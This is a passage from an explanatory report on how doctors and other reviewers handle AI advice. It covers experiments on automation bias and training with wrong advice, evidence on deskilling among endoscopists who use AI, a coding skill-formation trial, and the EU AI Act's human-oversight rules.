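A recent study in *Science* strengthens the argument. It compared o1-preview, OpenAI's first model designed to reason at length before answering, with hundreds of doctors on six kinds of clinical task. Narang reports that the model outperformed doctors on several common reasoning tasks. *“Thinking” AI Outperforms Human Doctors on Real-Life Data* notes that o1-preview was already obsolete when the study appeared, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o are older than o1-preview. As models improve, reviewers have fewer errors to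 correct and more chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Involving a doctor in the decision also helped in some comparisons. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a 2026 trial, students using a language model did better than either the model alone or students without it. This suggests that review doesn't always make a model's answers worse. However, the trial took place at one institution and used only three cases, all with characteristic symptoms. Cohen's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes Stanford-led research in which doctors using AI matched the chatbot's performance on difficult treatment decisions.

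Models also have weaknesses that don't always show in an overall score. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) reports a Harvard-led study in which current models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but did worse at listing the possibilities a doctor should consider beforehand. Doctors need that list early, when deciding which tests to order and which dangerous diseases to rule out, so a model that names the right disease once all the results are in may be less help at that stage.

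A more basic difficulty is that the vignettes gave the model the patient's history, examination findings and test results in clear prose, with most irrelevant details removed. In practice, someone has to ask the right questions, examine the patient and decide what to tell the model. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots working alone identified the relevant conditions in about 95% of test cases, but members of the public using the same chatbots did so in under 35%. A doctor would do much better than a member of the public, but the result shows that a model's score when working alone is a poor guide to how it will perform when someone else has to supply the facts.

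The second Pakistani trial offers some evidence that reviewers protect patients when AI advice is badly wrong. If the planted errors affected only the three altered cases, accuracy on the most likely diagnosis in those cases fell by about 37 points, from around 90% to about 54%. Under the trial's scoring, which MedPath sets out, a wrong diagnosis earned nothing and a reasonable alternative earned half marks. If the planted errors made the AI's leading diagnosis wrong in each of these cases, a hospital that followed the advice automatically would have scored at most 50%, and zero if none of the wrong diagnoses was a reasonable alternative. The doctors scored higher than that, partly because some never looked at the advice.

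The argument against review is therefore strongest when a written case contains all the relevant facts and the hospital has shown that the model outperforms its own doctors and that their overrides make results worse. Reviewing every answer in these cases would probably take time and reduce accuracy. The argument is much weaker when the doctor gathers the facts herself, or when a rare mistake could kill the patient. Such mistakes have little effect on average scores, and the red flags that Qazi described are the kind of detail a reviewer would most need to catch.

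A hospital could assign doctors to those cases and let the model handle the rest, but only if it could tell beforehand which cases were which. Its doctors would have to learn what the model's errors look like, and practice on wrong advice may teach this better than a course that focuses on prompting and general warnings.

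## Operators and students who practised on wrong advice

Psychologists had machine operators practise on wrong advice well before doctors had language models to review. Dietrich Manzey and others at the Berlin Institute of Technology used a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The system kept the cabin air within safe limits automatically until a valve leaked or a sensor broke. A diagnostic aid then raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Operators could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each reading stayed visible for only ten seconds, and they had two other small tasks to do at the same time.

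An operator who wasn't watching the system would miss a fault if the aid gave no alert, and one who didn't check the aid's diagnosis would order the wrong repair if that diagnosis was wrong.

### Hearing that an aid can fail and seeing it fail

In a 2006 experiment, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper gave some trainees wrong diagnoses during training and told the others only that the aid might fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports that the trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly. But they did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent, so they seem to have learned that the aid could give a wrong diagnosis but not that it could miss a fault.

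Bahner and colleagues then ran the reverse of that experiment with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students all learned to find and repair faults by hand in a four-hour session. Before using the aid, they all heard that it could fail and that they should check it. During training, half the students worked with an aid that missed two of ten faults, and the experimenter told them afterwards how well they had detected the faults. The other half worked with an aid that caught all ten, and neither group saw a wrong diagnosis in training.

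The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid failed to report the 10th and 13th, and misdiagnosed the 14th.

| | Trained with missed alarms | Only told the aid could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute before a fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first unreported fault | 18.2% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second unreported fault | 18.2% | 22.2% |
| Relevant readings checked after an alarm | About 60% | About 60% |
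| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Practice on missed alarms therefore made students better at noticing missed alarms but did not improve how they handled a wrong diagnosis. The numbers are small, since 18.2% is 2 people out of 11. The difference between the groups also disappeared by the second unreported fault, presumably because the students who had only heard a warning learned from the first. The practice still has some value, because people in a real plant or hospital are unprepared for the first failure.

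Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should cover every function of an aid and the ways each can fail. A radiologist who has practised on cancers an AI missed might check more carefully the scans it marks as clear, but still accept a wrong label on a scan it flags.

The students who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings on the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. Checking probably helped, but nobody assigned students to check more or less, so those who checked more may also have understood the system better. About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis did so even though they had looked at everything they needed to reject it.

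### After a single wrong diagnosis

A larger experiment with the same simulation did find that people who had received one wrong diagnosis were less likely to follow another. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) recruited 88 engineering students, who had to pass a test of diagnosing faults by hand before taking part. All of them were told that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect. Half then received a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session. Everyone later received a wrong diagnosis after a run of either 5 or 20 correct ones.

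| Correct diagnoses in between | Followed the final wrong diagnosis, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

The overall difference was statistically significant, but most of it came from the students who met the final error after only five correct diagnoses, about half an hour into the session. Among students who met it after 20 correct diagnoses, two hours in, the groups differed by one person. The protection may have faded by then, or the smaller difference may be due to chance, because so few people made the mistake. The researchers think the caution lasted, since students who had met an early failure kept checking 97.4% of the relevant readings throughout, compared with 92.0% for the others.

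Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had not checked all the relevant readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three, for example, said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it had been far too low. Reichenbach and colleagues call this looking but not seeing. A record that a doctor opened a scan therefore doesn't show that she took it in. An exercise should ask trainees to state what the evidence shows before they accept or reject the advice.

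Everyone in both experiments was warned, so the differences between groups measure what experience adds to a warning. The experiments can't measure the effect of the warning alone, because no group went without one.

Research on pilots is less encouraging about instruction. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that those with the aid had a far lower response rate than those who relied on the flight instruments alone. The volunteers were not working aircrew, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

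Two of the 44 students in Berlin who had already seen the aid fail still followed its next wrong diagnosis, so practice did not prevent the error there either. It does seem to have made the error less common, at least for a while, which would still be useful to a hospital.

### Judging the case before seeing the advice

A hospital can also require reviewers to look at the evidence before they see an AI's interpretation of it. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this order with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. The main analysis included 218 of them.

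The students read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. An answer counted as correct only if both matched an expert panel's choices. In one scenario, a pupil rarely volunteered answers but took notes and finished her work. The misleading advice was to call on pupils at random, on the assumption that her silence showed a lack of engagement. GPT-4 drafted the advice and Yan edited it, so that each student received six correct recommendations and six misleading ones.

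Some students recorded their own answer before seeing the advice, some saw the advice first, and some had no AI.

| | Judged first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer when the advice was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Correct answer when the advice was misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |

Students who judged before seeing the advice adopted right advice 39 percentage points more often than misleading advice. For students who saw the advice first, the gap was 19 points. The students who judged first were therefore better at telling right advice from wrong, an improvement that the car buyers given richer displays had not shown. With misleading advice, the students who judged first did about as well as those without AI, while those who saw the advice first did worse.

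Schoeffer and colleagues worried that people who answer first may cling to their initial guess. Yan found only a one-point difference in raw accuracy when the advice was right. Adjusting for students' baseline scores and other factors gave a larger estimated loss, equivalent to a fall from about 66% to 62% (confidence interval roughly 54% to 69%), so some clinging is quite possible.

That uncertainty matters because half the advice in the experiment was misleading. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and the students' accuracy with each kind of advice stays the same. On the raw figures, students who judge first would be right in 64.0% of cases and the others in 63.3%, so the advantage nearly disappears. If judging first instead lowers accuracy with right advice from 66% to 62%, those students would be about two percentage points less accurate overall. A hospital might still accept lower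 accuracy where wrong advice could be dangerous.

A trial with doctors found no clear benefit from letting them go first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration. Doctors gave their own diagnoses either before or after seeing the AI's, and the system then compared the two sets and criticised each diagnosis. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they went first and 85% when the AI went first. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher than those who went first.

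The two results are compatible. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors, and the AI scored 87% by itself, so doctors could gain just by agreeing with it more. Their trial therefore shows little about protection from bad advice, but it does show that the system could make a doctor's decisions worse. In the 146 cases in which the doctor had answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 and fell in 12.

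The AI system in the trial also had a fault that a hospital could easily build into its own software. Doctors who went first pasted their answers into the system before the AI produced what was meant to be an independent analysis. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 cases where the AI had gone first. A doctor who sees her own diagnoses repeated may mistake this for confirmation. The software could avoid the problem by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives hers.

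### Learning where a model goes wrong

Practice with a chatbot doesn't by itself show students which of its suggestions misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted an AI chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they noticed that it had changed their minds but apparently not whether the change had helped.

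The exercise had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the lecture or the practice made students better reviewers. Hayden and colleagues suggest that teaching staff lead a discussion after such exercises. This seems essential, because students who abandon a correct diagnosis and never find out have practised making that mistake.

A more targeted approach is to teach people the kinds of cases in which a model tends to fail. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, cite work by Mozannar and colleagues on giving people plain-language rules for when they can rely on an AI. Teachers could find these kinds of cases by comparing a model's past answers with the outcomes, then show trainees examples of each.

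Suppose an AI reads 1,000 X-rays. It is right on 95% of the 900 taken in the X-ray department and 60% of the 100 taken with a portable machine at the bedside, which makes 915 correct readings. A radiologist who is right on 75% of bedside X-rays could read those herself and follow the AI on the rest, for a total of 930. A colleague who is right on only 55% of bedside X-rays would lower the total to 910 by doing the same, even though the AI's error rate is eight times higher at the bedside than in the department. Trainees therefore need to learn how accurate both they and the AI are on difficult cases. The rule may also stop working when the developer updates the model.

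### Practice without the knowledge to spot an error

The Berlin students could diagnose every fault by hand and check the readings they needed with one click, but many medical students have neither advantage. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanations. When the explanations were misleading, students' confidence did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

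Teng and colleagues take this as a reason to teach critical appraisal, but they did not test whether it helps, and it may not be enough. A student who doesn't know how two diseases differ can't tell when an explanation mixes them up. If practice only makes her more suspicious, she will reject good advice as readily as bad, which lowers her accuracy when the AI is usually right.

Experiments with lay people support the same conclusion. Recchia and colleagues asked people recruited online to answer difficult questions outside their expertise, with help from a GPT-4 model that answered 75% of them correctly. They told all participants that the model was right most of the time, but not always. Half the participants first had to read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

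In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. This is discouraging, because teachers would normally recommend that novices look things up. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed earlier, more hopeful research and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they had information the model lacked.

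Practice on wrong advice is therefore most promising for people who could find the error if they looked, such as qualified doctors reviewing cases in their own specialty. Novices might still benefit from learning to recognise when they can't check an answer and should ask a senior colleague. An exercise could reward them for asking, though none of these studies tested that.

### Whether practice on errors breeds distrust

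Teachers might fear that trainees who practise catching an AI's mistakes will stop trusting it altogether. People's trust does fall sharply after a failure. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong diagnosis at the start. Yan also cites research in which people avoided algorithms after seeing them make errors.

In Berlin, though, the distrust was fairly specific. Students who had seen the aid miss faults watched more closely for missed faults but did not check its diagnoses any more than other students did. Bahner and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with an earlier study by Muir and Moray, in which distrust of one function of a system spread to other functions. Students who had seen a wrong diagnosis usefully checked the next one, and did not take significantly longer to decide. But checks in the simulation were quick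 and could show whether a diagnosis was right. A doctor who can check the advice only with an invasive test may reject it instead.

The Berlin experiments don't settle the objection, because the researchers did not report how often students rejected correct diagnoses. A warning without practice seems to have had too little effect there, since 80% of the students who received only a warning overlooked the first unreported fault. Warnings could still make people discount good advice in other settings, but only a trial that counts rejected correct answers would detect this. It is also unclear how long caution or distrust lasts. Chen, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Human-GenAI collaboration in clinical reasoning education*, reviewed 28 studies and found that most measured only short-term effects.

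Exercises packed with AI errors are also a concern because they teach the wrong base rate. Suppose a doctor notices that a laboratory result doesn't fit the AI's answer to a yes/no question, and that such mismatches are four times as common when the AI is wrong as when it is right (a likelihood ratio of 4). How she should respond still depends on how often the AI is wrong in general.

| | Half the advice is wrong | 5% of the advice is wrong |
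|---|---|---|
| Odds that the AI is wrong before she sees the mismatch | 1 to 1 | 1 to 19 |
| Odds after she sees it | 4 to 1 | 4 to 19 |
| Probability that the AI is wrong | 80% | 17% |

In an exercise where half the advice is wrong, a trainee would do well to override the AI whenever she saw a mismatch. If she did the same on a ward where 5% of the advice is wrong, about five in six of those overrides would replace a right answer with a wrong one. On the ward, a mismatch is a reason to look further before rejecting the advice.

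An exercise with only wrong advice would be worse still, because a trainee could get full marks by rejecting everything. Trainees need to see right and wrong advice in the proportions they will meet at work, and to lose marks for rejecting right advice as well as for accepting wrong advice.

A realistic exercise contains few errors to learn from. If 5% of the advice is wrong, a trainee who works through 100 cases will see about five mistakes, perhaps none of the most dangerous kind. A teacher could begin with a session containing many errors, tell trainees that the rate is artificially high, and then have them practise at the normal rate. Five errors are still too few to show whether one trainee has improved, so the teacher would have to combine results from many trainees or several sessions.

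## Polish endoscopists before and after AI, and the loss of skill

Practising on wrong AI advice helps only people who can still recognise an error, and daily use of AI might weaken that ability. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this loss of skill among doctors in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for cancers and adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer.

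In November and December 2021, four Polish centres began using an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. For a trial, the system switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done in roughly the three months before the centres introduced the AI with those done on days when it was off in the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

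Before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Later, on days without AI, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The percentage of patients with such a finding is called the adenoma detection rate, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. If the two groups of patients were alike, then in about 60 of every 1,000 patients the doctors missed growths they would have found a few months earlier.

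### Why detection might have fallen

The study had no comparison centres that never used AI, so something else that changed that winter, most obviously workload, could explain the fall. The doctors performed 795 of the colonoscopies studied in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. The researchers left the first 100 at each centre out of the second figure to give doctors time to get used to the system.

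Hurried doctors would withdraw the camera faster and find fewer growths, with or without AI. The researchers had no record of withdrawal times, so they couldn't check directly whether this happened. But these counts cover only diagnostic colonoscopies. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more diagnostic patients from the waiting list. The doctors' total workload may therefore have grown much less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies did.

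The patients also changed. The later group included more men and more sedated patients, which would normally raise detection. It was slightly younger, with a median age of 59 compared with 62, which would lower detection. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. Age alone could explain a six-point fall only if the share of patients aged 60 or over had dropped by about 29 percentage points. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged.

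Unrecorded differences between the two groups of patients are harder to rule out. Patients from the waiting list may have had a lower risk of adenomas, and the reason for referral was unknown for more than a third of patients in both periods. But lower-risk patients should also have had fewer cancers and fewer advanced adenomas (larger or more abnormal ones), and doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per patient in both periods, with six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are small, but they fit a less careful search for small growths better than they fit a healthier group of patients.

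If doctors had decided when to use the AI, they might have kept it for the patients they worried about most. Detection without AI would then have fallen even if their skill had not changed. The automatic schedule makes this unlikely, unless staff moved patients between days.

Two of the four centres started with much higher detection rates than the others, and their rates fell the most. Regression to the mean could explain this, since a centre that has had an unusually good few months tends to do worse in the next few. But it would also predict a rise at the centres with low rates, and detection fell at all four.

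When the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below their rate of 28.4% before they had any AI. A randomised trial of the same device had found a relative increase of about 20%, which would have raised their rate to about 34%. Detection therefore seems to have been lower than expected both with and without the AI. Tiredness or lower-risk patients could explain this. So could deskilling, if doctors had begun to search less carefully even with the AI running. The simpler explanation, that doctors relaxed only when it was off, fits these results less well.

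Chance is an unlikely explanation for the whole fall, but the study cannot settle how much of it was due to AI.

### Two studies that found no loss

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years after the centre installed AI in half its examination rooms. It compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and 2,356 without, matched so that the patients were similar. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed.

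| Country | Doctors | When researchers measured unaided work | Detection without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 19 experienced | On AI-free days, while doctors also used AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Japan | 53, excluding novices | In AI-free rooms, while doctors also used AI | Did not decline over three years |
| Norway | 6 experienced | After removal of the AI | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
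| Norway | 7 less experienced | After removal of the AI | 31.9% before, 36.3% after |

The Norwegian percentages aren't comparable with the Polish ones, because they are the share of patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, whether or not it was an adenoma. Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding such a polyp after the AI was withdrawn were somewhere between 24% lower and 12% higher than before. The 31% fall in the odds in the Polish study is outside that range.

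Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may weaken unaided performance only while doctors are still using it on other days. That would reconcile the Norwegian and Polish results, but not the Japanese one, because the Japanese doctors were also working both with and without AI during the same years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), those who had been good at finding adenomas before AI was introduced kept improving in their work without it.

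The contrary studies also have weaknesses. Doctors may improve over three years for ordinary reasons, which could hide a loss caused by AI. The less experienced Norwegians also had time to improve, with an average of about 17 months between the first phase and the last. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm. If AI makes doctors less careful only about small growths, as the steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland might suggest, this measure would not show the change.

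It is therefore reasonable to suspect that experienced endoscopists lose skill when they use AI, but one study supports this and two contradict it. None of the three randomly assigned some doctors to work without AI throughout, which would be the best test.

### Losing a skill, never learning it and learning it wrongly

Never-skilling, unlike deskilling, means failing to acquire a skill in the first place. This might happen to a trainee who has always had software to point out growths. Mis-skilling means learning the AI's errors. For example, if the software usually misses flat growths, a trainee who treats its marks as the correct answers may learn to ignore flat growths.

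The three problems need different tests. A hospital can detect deskilling by comparing a doctor's unaided work with her earlier results. A trainee has no earlier results, so the hospital would have to compare her with people who trained without AI. To detect mis-skilling, it would have to check whether a doctor's errors have become more like the AI's, because her overall accuracy could stay the same while that happened.

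All three threaten review, because a doctor usually needs the underlying skill to notice that the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI marks 80 of every 100 growths, and a doctor finds half of the 20 it misses. Together they find 90. If her skill declines and she finds only a quarter of those 20, the total falls to 85. This may not worry the hospital, especially if she found 70 by herself before it bought the AI.

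Now suppose the developer releases a worse version that marks only 60 growths. The doctor finds a quarter of the other 40, for a total of 70. With her old skill, she would have found half of them, for a total of 80. The AI's good performance had hidden how much skill she had lost, and the loss leads to more missed growths when the AI gets worse.

Early evidence on never-skilling in colonoscopy is fairly hopeful. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) is a retrospective study of six Polish endoscopists. In their later independent work, those who had trained with AI did better on quality measures than those trained conventionally. With only six doctors, differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result, but it does at least show that training with AI need not prevent someone from becoming competent.

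### Software engineers learning something new

A randomised trial with software engineers, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), gives more reason to worry about never-skilling. Researchers working with the AI company Anthropic recruited 52 engineers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half of them could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked.

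Everyone then took a quiz without AI. In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had not (p = 0.01). The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code most needs. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

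Engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. Shen and Tamkin think this probably made the engineers better at finding errors, but did not test that separately.

The researchers also watched recordings of how the engineers in the AI group had worked and sorted them into six patterns.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Left all the coding to it | 4 | 39% |
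| Asked a question or two, then left the coding to it | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on it to check the code and fix errors | 4 | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three groups averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the engineers without AI. Those who asked only about concepts were faster than every other group except the one that left all the coding to the AI. This suggests that people can still learn while using an AI assistant if they use it to understand the work.

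This finding is only suggestive, because the engineers chose how to use the AI. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers, and they might have scored well however they used it. This is another case of confounding, and the groups were also small, with two to seven people in each.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several other trials, which had mixed results. In trials with 1,222 participants, Liu and colleagues found that AI help improved people's work while they had it but worsened their later work without it, mainly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In a supervised experiment with 211 people, however, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised average scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Participants who had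 used the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

The trials had mixed results on whether AI helps or harms learning on average, but all three research teams found that people who asked AI to help them understand learned more than those who asked it for finished work. Participants chose their own approach, so these differences could all arise because good learners tend to ask for understanding.

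The coding trial provides little evidence about whether established experts lose skills. More than half of the engineers had been programming for at least seven years, but none had known Trio, so they had no skill in it to lose. They took the quiz minutes after a task lasting about half an hour. A doctor who uses AI while learning to read a new type of scan is in a similar position. The trial gives no reason to think that using AI would make a radiologist with twenty years' experience of chest X-rays forget how to read them.

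Anthropic expects the effect to be larger with coding agents, which can carry out whole programming tasks. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) states in its full title that such agents improve productivity but harm understanding.

### Whether training can prevent the loss

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that explainable AI and "cognitive forcing", which makes people think for themselves before they accept an answer, might protect against deskilling, but they did not test either. A hospital could also try courses in reasoning, regular work without AI, or new rules about when and how staff use it, and the evidence differs for each.

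**Courses in reasoning.** No trial covered here shows that training in causal or uncertainty reasoning prevents skill loss. The experiments described earlier on teaching causal diagrams, treatment claims, natural frequencies or forecasting did not measure whether people kept a professional skill while using AI. The trials in Pakistan tested trained doctors on six cases, which took too little time for skills to fade. Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence on skill loss after exposure to medical AI, the Polish one, and it did not test any training.

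Lessons on confounding also may not prevent the loss of skill by themselves. An endoscopist finds a flat growth by moving the camera well and recognising a slight change in the surface of the bowel, and such lessons exercise neither ability. They might help her keep the habit of asking whether an alert is plausible, but even that habit could fade.

**Regular work without AI.** Aviation is the usual precedent. Rosenbluth writes in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that deskilling is well documented in other fields and that pilots receive special training to keep up their skills in the age of autopilot. This shows that another profession takes the problem seriously, but not how often a doctor would need to practise or which of her skills would fade first. A pilot's ability to handle the controls may fade at a different rate from her ability to work out what is happening to the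 aircraft, and a reviewer of AI recommendations depends more on the second kind of ability.

The Polish study gives some reason to doubt this remedy. After the AI was introduced, the doctors still performed 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies, or 47%, without it. If AI did cause the fall in detection, working unaided almost half the time was not enough to prevent it. The Japanese doctors showed no decline under a similar arrangement, so unaided work may help in some conditions, or the Polish doctors may not have been losing skill.

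The doctors in Poland were also working without AI, not practising, because nobody told them after each examination which growths they had missed. A training session could give doctors this feedback by using recorded colonoscopies in which specialists had already identified every growth they could find. It could also include planted AI errors, so that doctors practised catching them.

Practising on recorded cases would also avoid a possible harm to patients. In the months after AI was introduced, Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients examined with it and 22.4% of those examined without it. The difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, every 100 examinations done without AI for practice would leave about three more patients with undetected adenomas.

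**Changes in how people use AI.** The coding trial suggests that trainees should ask an assistant for explanations and hints but write the answer themselves. A hospital could set its software to withhold the full answer until the trainee has recorded her own. Yan's trainee teachers resisted misleading advice better when they judged each case first, but that experiment measured their answers while they could see the advice, so it doesn't show whether judging first preserves skill over months.

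A hospital could also limit AI to the doctors it helps. In Norway, the less experienced doctors found polyps of 5 mm or more in 39.5% of patients with AI, up from 31.9% without it, while the experienced doctors gained nothing. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving trainees and early-career doctors priority. This would spare experienced doctors any risk of deskilling and, at least with that system, give up little benefit. It would also concentrate AI use among the doctors most at risk of never developing the skill, so their supervisors would need to check how they perform without AI.

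Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*, reports that Banner Health, a US hospital system, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees. Its president of academic delivery warned that AI may be eroding clinical skills unnoticed. Screening tools in advance is sensible, but it depends on knowing which ones cause harm, and the colonoscopy studies show that this is hard to establish even for one widely used system. A hospital would learn more by continuing to measure what its trainees can do unaided after a tool is introduced.

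Staff may welcome such checks. In a US survey reported in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Their worry isn't evidence that they have lost skills, though, and people who rely on AI may misjudge how well they would manage without it.

### When a skill can safely lapse

Preserving every skill would take a lot of effort, and some skills may not be worth it. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Rosenbluth that the big question about deskilling is whether it matters. New technology has often made old skills obsolete without harm. Few doctors today could examine a heart and lungs without a stethoscope as well as eighteenth-century doctors did, and patients are no worse off.

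Patients care about the result, whoever finds the growth. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre summed up this side of the argument as "who cares if more cancer is identified". A large national comparison reported by HMP Global Learning Network gives this view some support. In the AI era, 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy, compared with 0.21% of similar patients before it. Other improvements in colonoscopy over the same years could account for part of the difference, but a system that uses AI might still prevent more cancer even if its doctors find fewer growths unaided.

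The argument depends on whether anyone still needs the skill. A hospital can let the skill lapse if the AI will be available whenever a patient needs it, results with the AI are at least as good as skilled doctors achieved before, and someone without the skill can detect the AI's failures.

The second condition was not clearly met in Poland. The doctors' detection rate was 25.3% with AI, compared with 28.4% before they had used it. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, so AI may have made up for whatever had changed. But the study provides no evidence that patients were better off than before.

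The last condition is usually the hardest to meet. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist at University College Hospital in London, told Rosenbluth that AI differs from earlier tools because it needs long-term human oversight. Developers train an algorithm on data from a particular time, and its performance can change as the world changes. A doctor can tell that a stethoscope is broken without knowing the older methods, but she may be unable to tell that an AI has begun to miss a certain kind of growth unless she or somebody else can find those growths without it. The expert quoted by the Science Media Centre answered the opposing argument in a similar way, saying that a biased AI left unsupervised could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale.

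Sometimes someone other than the reviewer can keep the skill. If a computer calculates a drug dose from a patient's weight, most doctors can forget the arithmetic as long as a pharmacist checks a sample of doses and anyone can repeat the calculation. A hospital could treat some kinds of image reading the same way, with a small team of specialists regularly reading a sample of scans without AI and comparing their findings with the AI's.

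Colonoscopy is poorly suited to this arrangement. The doctor controls the camera, so a specialist who watches the recording later can see only the parts of the bowel that the doctor examined. If the doctor and the AI both miss a growth, it may go undetected until the patient's next colonoscopy, which could be years away.

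## What EU law and professional bodies require of reviewers

If patients depend on someone noticing when an AI fails, the hospital has to decide who will do this and what they must be able to do. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes this partly a legal matter. It distinguishes providers, the companies that develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, the organisations that use it, such as hospitals.

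Three articles of the EU AI Act concern reviewers. Article 4 covers AI literacy among staff in general. Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need a safety assessment by an outside body. Article 14 requires providers to make human oversight possible, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign it to suitable people. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific rules, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025).

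### A weaker duty to teach staff about AI

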